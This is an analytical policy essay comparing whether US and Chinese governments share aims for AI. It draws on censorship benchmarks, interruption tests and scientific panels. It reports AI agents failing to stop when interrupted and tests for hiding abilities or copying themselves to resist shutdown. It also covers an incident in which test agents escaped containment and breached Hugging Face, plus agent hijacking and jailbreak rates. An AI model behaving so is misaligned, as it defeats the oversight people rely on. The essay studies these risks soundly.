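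Political questions and control questions need separate scores. Zeng and colleagues similarly separate universal human values from those of a nation or industry. Control questions test whether a model stops when a person interrupts it, lets its operators correct it, and shows its full ability when tested. The tester has to give the model a task and watch what it does, since a model can write that it welcomes correction and then keep working when told to stop.

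Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, and should preferably come from more than one country. Software can do some of the grading but makes mistakes. The classifier built for *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* was 91 percent accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text. If such mistakes are more common for one country's models, they can make models from different countries appear to differ when they don't.

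### Subtracting the differences within each country

Suppose a tester puts 200 questions to four Chinese and four American models. The 16 pairs with one model from each country disagree on an average of 60 questions, or 30 percent. The 12 pairs from the same country disagree on an average of 48, or 24 percent, even though both models in each pair come under the same government. Only the difference of 12 questions, or 6 percentage points, could reflect a national effect, and that is an upper limit because training data, customers and technical ability also differ between countries.

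The limit applies to effects that a country's models share. If only half of a country's companies follow a rule, the rule increases disagreement among that country's models, and the subtraction removes part of the rule's effect. Testers should therefore publish the disagreement within each country separately.

The 6-point gap could also be luck. To check, the tester can divide the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, ignoring nationality, and compare the gaps. If nationality made no difference, the real division would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 percent, of producing the largest gap. With three models from each country there are only 10 possible divisions, so even the most extreme result would occur by luck one time in ten.

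An overall figure can also hide where the disagreement is. In the table below, 40 of the 200 questions are political and the other 160 concern control.

| | Questions | Cross-country pairs disagree on | Same-country pairs disagree on | Candidate for a national effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 40 | 24 (60%) | 12 (30%) | 30 points |
| Control | 160 | 36 (22.5%) | 36 (22.5%) | None |
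| All questions | 200 | 60 (30%) | 48 (24%) | 6 points |

The two governments might want very different things from a chatbot's politics, and the results would not distinguish their aims on control. An analyst who reported only the 6 points would miss both.

### How models handle politics

No published study follows this whole design, but several follow parts of it. The study by Buyl and colleagues covers the widest range of countries. They are publicly funded academics in Belgium and Spain, with no model of their own to promote. They collected each model's descriptions of political figures in up to six languages, then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly, which tends to produce unstable answers. However, each model graded its own descriptions,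 so a model that treats praise of a leader as normal might rate a flattering description as neutral.

Buyl and colleagues labelled the people with 61 political tags and looked for the main dimensions along which the ratings differed. The strongest accounted for about 55 percent of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in Western languages were towards the progressive end, and answers in other languages were towards the conservative end. A weaker dimension, which accounted for 11 percent, had criticism of China at one end. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two and both were small.

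Western models were more favourable to people associated with equality, minorities and human rights. When Buyl and colleagues compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, and the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the models differed in both language and country, this comparison can't show how much each contributes. Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were far apart, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable than Baidu's to figures who support the United States and Europe, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba is aiming at foreign users.

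Refusals show a clearer national difference. Pan and Xu asked each question 100 times. In Chinese, the five models from OpenAI and Meta refused at most 2.8 percent of the time, while the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time. Switching from Chinese to English lowered refusals, but by much less than the gap between the two groups. The gap was much narrower on 30 less sensitive topics. It should have been about as wide there if the cause were simply that Chinese developers had less money or different customers.

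Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek, but only about 8 percent of its answers were completely inaccurate. Most of the models date from 2023, so the exact figures are old. Pan declares shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu declares shares in Microsoft. Both report that these holdings had no influence on the research.

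CAISI has a more obvious interest in the outcome. The White House's AI plan told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

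These figures are plausible given Pan and Xu's, but they come from a single Chinese developer, so we can't tell from them whether the cause is Chinese law or something specific to DeepSeek. The measure also covers only one government's talking points. An American model that repeated the US government's position on every subject would score zero. CAISI later tested models from two more Chinese companies with a larger set of questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's most censored model, but had very low censorship scores in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, so we can't use them to tell whether Chinese models became more or less censored between the two evaluations.

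American companies test their own models for neutrality. Fortune reports that Anthropic gave Claude 94 percent for political even-handedness on its own evaluation. This evaluation measures something different from CAISI's, and a company that sells to federal agencies has a reason to score well on it.

More recently, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models in April 2026 with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Chinese. The questions ranged from cooking to political opposition. When asked about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi K2.5 praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, official Chinese messages replaced much of the proper response in 24 percent of English answers and 59 percent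 of Chinese answers.

Those averages hide large differences between companies. In English, the rate was 41 percent for Kimi, 35 for DeepSeek, 14 for Alibaba's Qwen and 8 for Zhipu's GLM-5. In Chinese, GLM-5's rate rose to 62 percent and Qwen's hardly changed. But when asked in English about another country's policy on Taiwan, all four often answered with Beijing's position, from 42 percent of the time for GLM-5 to 86 percent for Qwen. Chinese law probably has more influence on the answers about Taiwan, where every company's model does the same thing, than on the answers about topics where Kimi and Qwen differ.

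CEIAS tested only Chinese models, so its results don't show how often a French or American model would bring up China unprompted. Claude, an American model, scored the answers, and the researcher asked each question only once, through a service that passes requests to various hosts. The idea for the test came from an Estonian intelligence report that treated DeepSeek's behaviour as a threat. The results may still be right, but someone who doesn't start from that view should repeat the test and include models from other countries for comparison.

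Political restrictions may also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with politics. CEIAS cites researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, who found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 percent more likely. A tester who wants to measure safety without this effect should therefore keep such details out of the task.

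### Stopping when told to

Much less is known about control. The most useful comparison comes from China, where Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from five American and five Chinese companies for *ForesightSafety Bench*. They found no standard test of whether an AI agent stops when a person interrupts a long task it has strong incentives to finish, so they wrote one. Failure rates on it ranged from 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100 percent for GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

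The American models failed 43 percent of the time on average and the Chinese ones about 24 percent, which might suggest that China is better at keeping AI under control. But models from the same country differed almost as much as models from different countries. Two models from different countries had failure rates 36 points apart on average. For two from the same country the figure was 33 points, averaging the American and Chinese results. Only about 3 points are left as candidates for a national effect. (The paper gives two of the Chinese rates as 0.09 and 0.11, which look like fractions among percentages, but the result is almost the same whichever way one reads them.)

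The same calculation for Pan and Xu's refusal rates in Chinese gives a very different answer.

| Measure | Average gap, different countries | Average gap, same country | Candidate for a national effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions on Chinese politics (Pan and Xu) | About 33.5 points | About 13.5 points | About 20 points |
| Failing to stop when interrupted (Tong and colleagues) | About 36 points | About 33 points | About 3 points |

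The comparison is rough because it uses each model's overall rate, and two models with the same rate may fail on different questions. The two studies also used different models from different years. Still, nationality seems to matter much more for political content than for whether a model stops. Models do differ enormously on control, but mostly by company and version. DeepSeek's ordinary V3.2 failed 33 percent of the time, a third as often as its Speciale version, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o failed only 11 percent of the time.

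Rates of exactly 100 percent deserve some suspicion. Tong and colleagues see them as a dangerous fixation on the goal, but a model could also fail every time because it misreads the form the interruption takes. Another team should repeat the test with differently worded interruptions before anyone relies on it. National loyalty doesn't seem to have shaped the results. Though several of the testers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, they rank Anthropic's models as the safest overall and severely criticise DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

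The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs wider tests of this kind. Its latest report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), applies the same tests to eight Chinese and five American models. They check whether a model lies under pressure, hides its abilities during a test, or copies itself to other machines when someone keeps trying to shut it down. The report found that making just 1 to 5 percent of a model's training examples faulty can make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. This weakness comes from the training method, which developers in both countries use.

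Western results seem to agree, though the evidence is thin. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the Shanghai laboratory's findings on extreme risks similar to his own company's. Singer doesn't specify which tests or models Clark meant. The article also argues for talks between the two governments, and similar findings would help that case.

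The American government's published tests of Chinese models mostly concern harm prevention. The closest they come to testing control is agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document make an agent work for an attacker instead of its user. In 2025 CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. In July 2026 it found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2, although the model was less resistant than the American closed models to attacks that software tailored to it. So not all Chinese models were easy to hijack. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models in the test, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

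The choice of models can decide which country looks safer. In CAISI's test with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Tong and colleagues used other attacks, which succeeded about 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and more than 30 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its report would give readers too favourable an impression of American models in general.

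Comparable data on control are therefore still missing. For a proper comparison, several testers from both countries would need to give the same interruption tasks to the same models and publish the results for each question. The international network of safety institutes couldn't do this alone because China isn't a member.

### Similar behaviour without similar aims

Even if a good test found no national difference on control, that wouldn't show that the governments agree. Developers everywhere read the same papers and train their models in much the same way. Tong and colleagues based their idea of safe interruption on work by Google's DeepMind. The first edition of the Shanghai laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists the British institute's testing software in its references. These shared methods could make models behave alike even if one government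 cared about control and the other didn't.

A developer can also copy another model's behaviour by training on its answers. If a Chinese model learned from an American one to stop when asked, even by accident, its behaviour would be no evidence of what Beijing wants. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that DeepSeek appeared to have built its model with stolen American technology, but the committee exists to investigate China and is hardly neutral. DeepSeek says, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its model may have learned from them indirectly. The company denies deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

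The objection weakens evidence from similarities more than evidence from differences. Shared methods and copied answers should make models more alike, so any remaining difference needs another cause. If DeepSeek's model did learn from OpenAI's answers, it would also have picked up some of the tendency of OpenAI's models to discuss Chinese politics, and somebody must have worked to remove it. The differences on political questions are therefore fairly good evidence of a Chinese value-content goal. Similar behavior on tests of control, however, would be poor evidence that countries share a control goal.

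Changes over time could help separate aims from copying. Suppose China makes its planned safety standard for agents binding, and over the next year the failure rate on interruption tests falls from 24 to 10 percent for Chinese models and from 43 to 38 percent for American ones. Improvements in shared methods might explain a fall of 5 points in both countries, leaving 9 points of the Chinese decline that the standard might explain. The case would be stronger if nearly every Chinese developer improved, including those with no sign of having trained on American answers. At present, Chinese models' failure rates range from 5 percent or less to 100 percent, so even if the Chinese government wants models that stop when told, it has not yet got all its developers to build them.

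## What brings governments' aims together or drives them apart

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump took office in January 2025, they did not put a second round on the agenda until he and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes this sequence. Trump and Xi were in office both while the talks were stalled and when they agreed to resume them, so something other than a change of leader must have revived the talks.

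A government's beliefs about AI can change faster than its goals. If two governments fear different things because they have seen different evidence, better evidence may bring them closer. Evidence may not help when their goals differ, and it could even worsen the disagreement by showing each government how much is at stake.

### Scientific assessments

A scientific assessment influences what governments believe about AI. Experts from many countries review the research, agree on what it supports and give every government the same account. This can bring governments closer on control and harm prevention, which depend partly on facts about how AI behaves. It can do little to resolve disagreements over value content or strategic goals, because no experiment can establish whether a chatbot should uphold the core socialist values or which country should lead in AI.

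The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned one such assessment. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and that the more than 100 contributing experts had full discretion over the content. China backed this second edition. The United States had backed the first but declined to back the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed at the time.

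The split was plainer at the United Nations. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later voted on its 40 members. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, and that the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The panel had no findings yet, so she was objecting to the institution itself. A government that rejects a panel from the start will find it easy to ignore later, and the United States matters more than most. According to the panel's preliminary report, as described in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026),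 the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covers a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions that could lead to loss of control came together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Governments that adopted this definition in a joint text would have less room to mean different things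 by "human control".

Governments also have a selfish reason to cooperate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, points out that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Even a government that wanted only to protect itself would learn something from incidents in other countries.

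The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen, which is honest but limits how persuasive it can be. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to race, an ambitious government that trusted the other had reason to hold back once it put the chance of losing control at about 13 percent. Two officials could accept every sentence of the brief and still fall on opposite sides of that threshold, with one putting the chance at 2 percent and the other at 30.

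The panel's independence also makes its findings easier for governments to reject. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no UN body approves what they write. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but makes the summaries awkward to disown.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the diagnosis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did exactly what its makers had built it to do. If developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and leave the rules weak, they say, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They would make companies liable for such failures instead of treating them as a technical mystery. They also warn against reading motives into the messages that agents write, because these reflect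 only what text is plausible given the training data and the context.

The panel partly agrees. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the break-in, but it worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. If bad security was the whole problem, companies that take more care should stop having such incidents, but if training is at fault, the incidents will continue even in well-run laboratories. A government could believe either account and still want AI under human control, but it would probably start with liability law if it blamed security and with alignment research if it blamed training.

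### Experts who carry ideas home

Expert networks reach governments through people officials already trust. The political scientist Emanuel Adler partly credited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to such a network. American scientists' case for arms control reached Moscow through their Soviet contacts. This required experts on both sides to accept the same reasoning and have access to people in power.

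AI experts seem to have found some common ground across countries. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together to draft joint statements on extreme risks, and the Singapore Consensus also covers loss of control. The experts' access to people in power is harder to judge. China's Framework 3.0 includes loss of control, which also concerns Western researchers, so the idea reached a Chinese standards committee. The framework's drafters may have heard it from colleagues at a meeting or read about it in papers.

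Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and takes part in the Dialogues, so a government that distrusts his judgement has a reason to discount all three. The many other experts involved make this less serious, but an analyst who counted the three as independent sources would still overstate the agreement.

### Alarm in several capitals

An incident can change officials' beliefs faster than a report can, because officials have to answer questions about an incident at once. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that concern about AI rose in both Washington and Beijing after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that a model could carry out a new level of cyberattack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*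 (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days and that the FBI became involved.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart their talks in May, after the release of Mythos but two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the talks. The attack is a more plausible cause of what followed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. The UN panel's brief and the leaders' Call for Control both followed on 21 September. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief and welcomed the leaders' initiative.

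*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council two days later. But the event that led Finland and Norway to ask for a new institution did not persuade Trump to accept one, although he and Xi agreed that same week on a channel for reporting incidents. Alarm can bring governments closer on the goal of control without reducing their disagreement over who should enforce it.

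Events can also push governments apart. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, describe the summer from a Swedish perspective. On 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, which they could use to find flaws in their own software. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut them off. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Europeans learned from the cutoff that they depend on a foreign government's permission, and from the attack that a leading company could lose control of its own models. Fear of uncontrolled agents gives them a reason to work more closely with Washington, but they also have a reason to build European models in case they are cut off again.

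Whether an AI incident unites governments also depends heavily on whose developer is at fault. Incidents probably unite them best when neither side can easily blame the other. When China's minister of state security warned that American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure, he was describing a danger from the United States at least as much as one from AI.

### The wish to win and the fear of a trap

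Scott Bessent, who speaks for the US government on AI talks with China, has also been the most blunt about wanting the US to win. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, telling an audience that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

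Bessent seems not to mean this quite literally. A government that did could never accept a limit that might make it lose the lead, however great the danger. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The same article recalls that when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The wish to win is a strategic goal, but it also affects control, since testing and oversight take time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead.

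Bessent has also said that the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". That lead may be thin. According to Stanford figures cited by Fudan University, in March 2026 the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 lags by eight months suggests a wider gap. If the lead shrinks, Washington could decide that it needs an agreement more, or that an agreement has become too risky.

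Two governments that would both prefer restraint can still fail to agree on it if each suspects that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down. Singer blames the failure of the Geneva talks on different expectations: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. An American could have concluded that China cared about safety only as a way to get chips, and a Chinese diplomat that the Americans wanted safety promises from a country they were trying to hold back.

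Even an inspection can make another government more suspicious. In January 2026 the US government made sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China conditional on receiving a share of the revenue and on the chips passing through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University, these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

Verification ought to reduce such fears, because each government could see that the other was keeping its word. But Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, thinks China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The suspicion that makes verification necessary also leads governments to refuse it. Both governments might accept less intrusive checks, such as counting the chips in a data centre, but these would show very little about how a model behaves.

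### Political systems and changes of government

Differences between political systems matter most for value content. A ruling party that never faces a free election has strong reasons to control what chatbots say about it. Elected governments also have goals for value content. Fudan University quotes Bessent as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who read this might doubt that American safety proposals were only about safety.

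A country's political system seems to predict its position on international oversight less well. America's democratic allies voted with China and Russia for the UN panel. Chatham House says the alliance between the United States and Europe is turning into a "coalition of capabilities", in which governments exchange economic benefits and rely less on shared democratic principles.

A new government can quickly drop its predecessor's commitments if they rest on a leader's signature rather than law. The Geneva talks and American support for the Safety Report both ended this way. A treaty would last longer, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to vote for it.

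An administration can also change course without an election. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory role in March 2026, and Fudan University partly attributes Bessent's prominence on AI to this change. Mythos appeared a few weeks later, so the renewed talks shouldn't be credited to Sacks's move alone. When comparing an administration's positions over time, an analyst should record which official was in charge of AI as well as who was president.

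### What different observers think is feasible

Singer thinks the American and Chinese governments share an interest in managing the most extreme risks, and that they should limit their talks to those. He rejects a grand bargain, and any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He wants them to discuss how to test models, but with limits on what either side reveals. For example, neither should share specialist knowledge of biology that could make misuse easier, or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data.

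A GCSP essay supports a similarly narrow approach with examples from history. Governments began with practical measures in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and built broader arrangements later. For AI, the essay proposes a common definition of a critical incident and a duty to report one within about 72 hours.

This view fits what Washington and Beijing have done so far, but a lot depends on which extreme risks they mean. Bessent described the protocol he hoped to agree with China as a way to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Keeping models away from terrorists helps prevent harm but doesn't restrict the governments' own use of AI. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test without a person directing the individual steps. Governments can agree to prevent misuse fairly easily because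 they have a common enemy, but an agreement on keeping AI under control would have to restrain their own developers.

Chatham House expects rivalry to prevent any substantial agreement until a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. UN bodies that work by consensus tend to settle for what the least willing member will accept, and regulators have too little money to check what companies tell them. The EU allotted €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026.

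The argument about incentives leaves out what Washington could gain from a limit that applied to both countries. American law can restrain American companies, but it can't make a Chinese developer test its models. The real dispute is whether that gain would be worth a smaller lead. The events of 2026 only partly tested the prediction about crises, because they alarmed several governments but, by 80,000 Hours' account, caused no significant damage. Governments responded with declarations and a channel for warnings, which is roughly what one would expect if binding limits required something worse.

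In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN. He finds that these bodies increasingly agree on what AI governance should achieve but use different methods, which he calls "functional equivalence". On transparency, for example, members of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC leave final authority with human decision-makers, ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov expects this convergence to last because it comes from shared problems rather than a negotiated bargain.

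The documents are less independent than this suggests, since many governments belong to several of the bodies. The United States and China, for example, both belong to the UN, the G20 and APEC. Turbov's list of priorities includes data protection, workforce adaptation and uses of AI in health, but not keeping advanced systems under human control. He also stretches the idea of equivalence, because a woman who learns that a machine refused her loan may still have no way to get the decision changed. Equivalence could work well for human control, though. One government might require a shutdown mechanism by statute and another through a state licence, and the difference wouldn't matter as long as somebody checked that both mechanisms worked.

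Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers pool their chips, energy, data and researchers to build frontier models together, with each member guaranteed access and some say over training. They acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational computing power for AI, that nobody has demonstrated the newest methods of training across distant data centres at the largest scale, and that the partnership wouldn't automatically be more careful than a private company. The partnership would probably bring its members' aims closer, because they would have to settle what their model may say and who may stop it, but it would also add another competitor in developing frontier models.

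The least ambitious argument for dialogue is that it provides information. Chow reports a talk by Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. Governments can hold such dialogue without sharing an aim, so it isn't evidence that they share one. It could still reveal that the other side fears the same dangers, which matters if both governments are willing to hold back but neither trusts the other to do so. However, Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials expect that, they will send diplomats instead of engineers, and both sides will learn less.

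### The case against common values

Agreement among governments on which values AI should be aligned to may not be desirable, even if they could achieve it. The strongest states are best placed to supply the common values, because American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), which summarises the UN panel's preliminary report, notes that many developing countries depend on technologies they can't build, inspect, audit or adapt. If Washington spread its values worldwide through AI, a school in Malawi that relied on American software would receive them whether or not Malawi's government had agreed.

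Weaker states have asked for a say. Turbov describes a 2022 African Union declaration that Africans should set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI instead of importing other people's. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the American think tank Brookings, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together. Governments can state their views there, but the companies that train AI models still decide how those models behave.

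If strong states cooperate on AI, weaker ones could lose more than a say in decisions. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, an online essay, suggests that if the great powers must cooperate to survive advanced AI, they may stop challenging each other over anything that could endanger that cooperation. The United States might then say less about Taiwan or Tibet. The essay gives no example of this happening over AI. But the United States and China have already suspended technology restrictions as part of a trade truce, so they might plausibly bargain over other countries' interests too.

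Aligning AI to common values could also suppress differences worth keeping. Societies disagree about what children should read and when a family should decide for a patient, and no scientific panel could prove one answer right. If every model gave the same answer, people would lose the chance to see how the alternatives worked out.

Governments can misuse this argument to defend censoring their own people. Differences between peoples are a good reason not to impose American values on Malawi, but the rules that shape models come from governments, whose preferences may differ from those of their citizens. When a Chinese model refuses to discuss a protest that the state suppressed, it reflects what the Communist Party prefers, and Chinese citizens have had no free vote on the matter.

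### Control by which humans?

One reply is that governments can avoid these dangers by agreeing only that people should control AI. If people can direct and correct every system, each country can choose its own values and change them later. This is partly right, because a system that nobody can correct would keep whatever values it had. People therefore need some control over AI to preserve any variety of values.

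But the people who control an AI may not be the people whose values are at stake. When the US government ordered the June suspension of Mythos 5, Anthropic switched the model off, and the European agencies using it had no part in the decision. Humans were in control of the model, so a treaty that required only "human control" would not have prevented this.

The same problem arises within a country. Suppose a tax authority uses a model to choose which returns to audit, and a minister orders it to select opposition donors. A model that people can fully direct will carry out the order, though a human official might have refused. The National quotes Bengio as warning of the dangers if some people "seek to abuse the power that AI could give them". Better methods of control would make this kind of abuse easier. A ruling party and its opponents could therefore both demand human control of AI while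 each hoped to take that control from the other.

Governments could reduce the problem by specifying who can stop, change or withdraw an AI system. They might agree that the country where a system operates can always stop it there, but this would not have helped the Europeans in June, who wanted to keep their systems running. They might require two institutions to approve any change to a model that the state uses on its citizens, but this would not protect people in a country where one party controls both institutions. Or they might let users abroad keep their own copies of a model's weights, so that no foreign government could withdraw it. Those users could then give the model their own values, but nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.

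## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Evidence about governments' aims changes with new summits, orders and incidents, so anyone tracking whether governments are converging will have to repeat the judgement. Without a fixed procedure, an analyst may treat a signature as strong evidence one year and an empty gesture the next, then mistake this change of method for a change in the governments' aims.

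### A repeatable procedure

The analyst should first choose which governments to compare and turn each of the four goals into a question with a definite answer. For control, the question might be whether a government wants people to be able to stop every advanced AI system, including the ones its own army uses. "Does it favour human control?" is too vague, because nearly every government would say yes.

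Next come the indicators, with at least one from each class of evidence. For control, the analyst could record:

- whether a binding text requires developers to be able to interrupt their models
- whether both governments' accounts of a meeting contain the same promise
- what share of new AI spending goes to control research
- whether the governments' institutes have exchanged results from shutdown tests
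- how often each country's models fail to stop when told

The analyst should write down beforehand which results would count as evidence for a shared goal and which against, because awkward results are easy to explain away afterwards.

Analysts also have to fix the baseline date early. One who wanted to show that the United States and China were converging on control could start in February 2025, just after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. One who wanted to show the opposite could start in November 2023, when both governments signed the Bletchley declaration.

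Coders can then record changes every six months, and again when a new administration takes office. Fixed dates matter because a summit produces a week of friendly statements, and a judgement made that week would be too optimistic. Each entry, including one that records no change, needs a date, the operative words, an archived copy of the source, the goal it concerns and the reason for the coding.

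Two people should code the same evidence independently. The share of entries on which they agree can overstate their consistency, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose they agree on 40 of 50 entries, or 80 percent, and each marks 70 percent of the entries "silent" and the rest "present". If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed about 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 42 percentage points that they achieved, which here is 22 points, or about 52 percent. That result suggests that the rules need clearer definitions. A third person can settle the disputed entries, but the coders should publish both original answers along with the rules.

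*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind on a large scale. Researchers collected documents from 135 countries and territories in the original languages and justified every entry. A coordinator checked their work, a separate reviewer assessed it, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries. The project archived its sources and logged each correction. When it changed the definitions for the second edition, it reclassified the old evidence under the new ones, and it doesn't use overall scores to compare the editions. The work needed more than 160 people, but someone monitoring two or three governments could follow the same steps with far fewer.

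### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose coders score the distance between two invented governments on each goal, from 0 to 10. For strategic goals, they score how badly the governments' desired outcomes would conflict, since two governments that both want first place would otherwise look identical.

| Goal | Distance at baseline | Distance three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 3 |
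| Harm prevention | 3 | 3 |
| Value content | 7 | 7 |
| Strategic | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The governments halved the gap between their positions on control, but their strategic conflict nearly doubled, so the average shows almost no change. Someone planning a treaty on shutdown mechanisms needs to know both facts, because the governments now agree more on what the treaty should achieve but may also have more to gain by breaking it.

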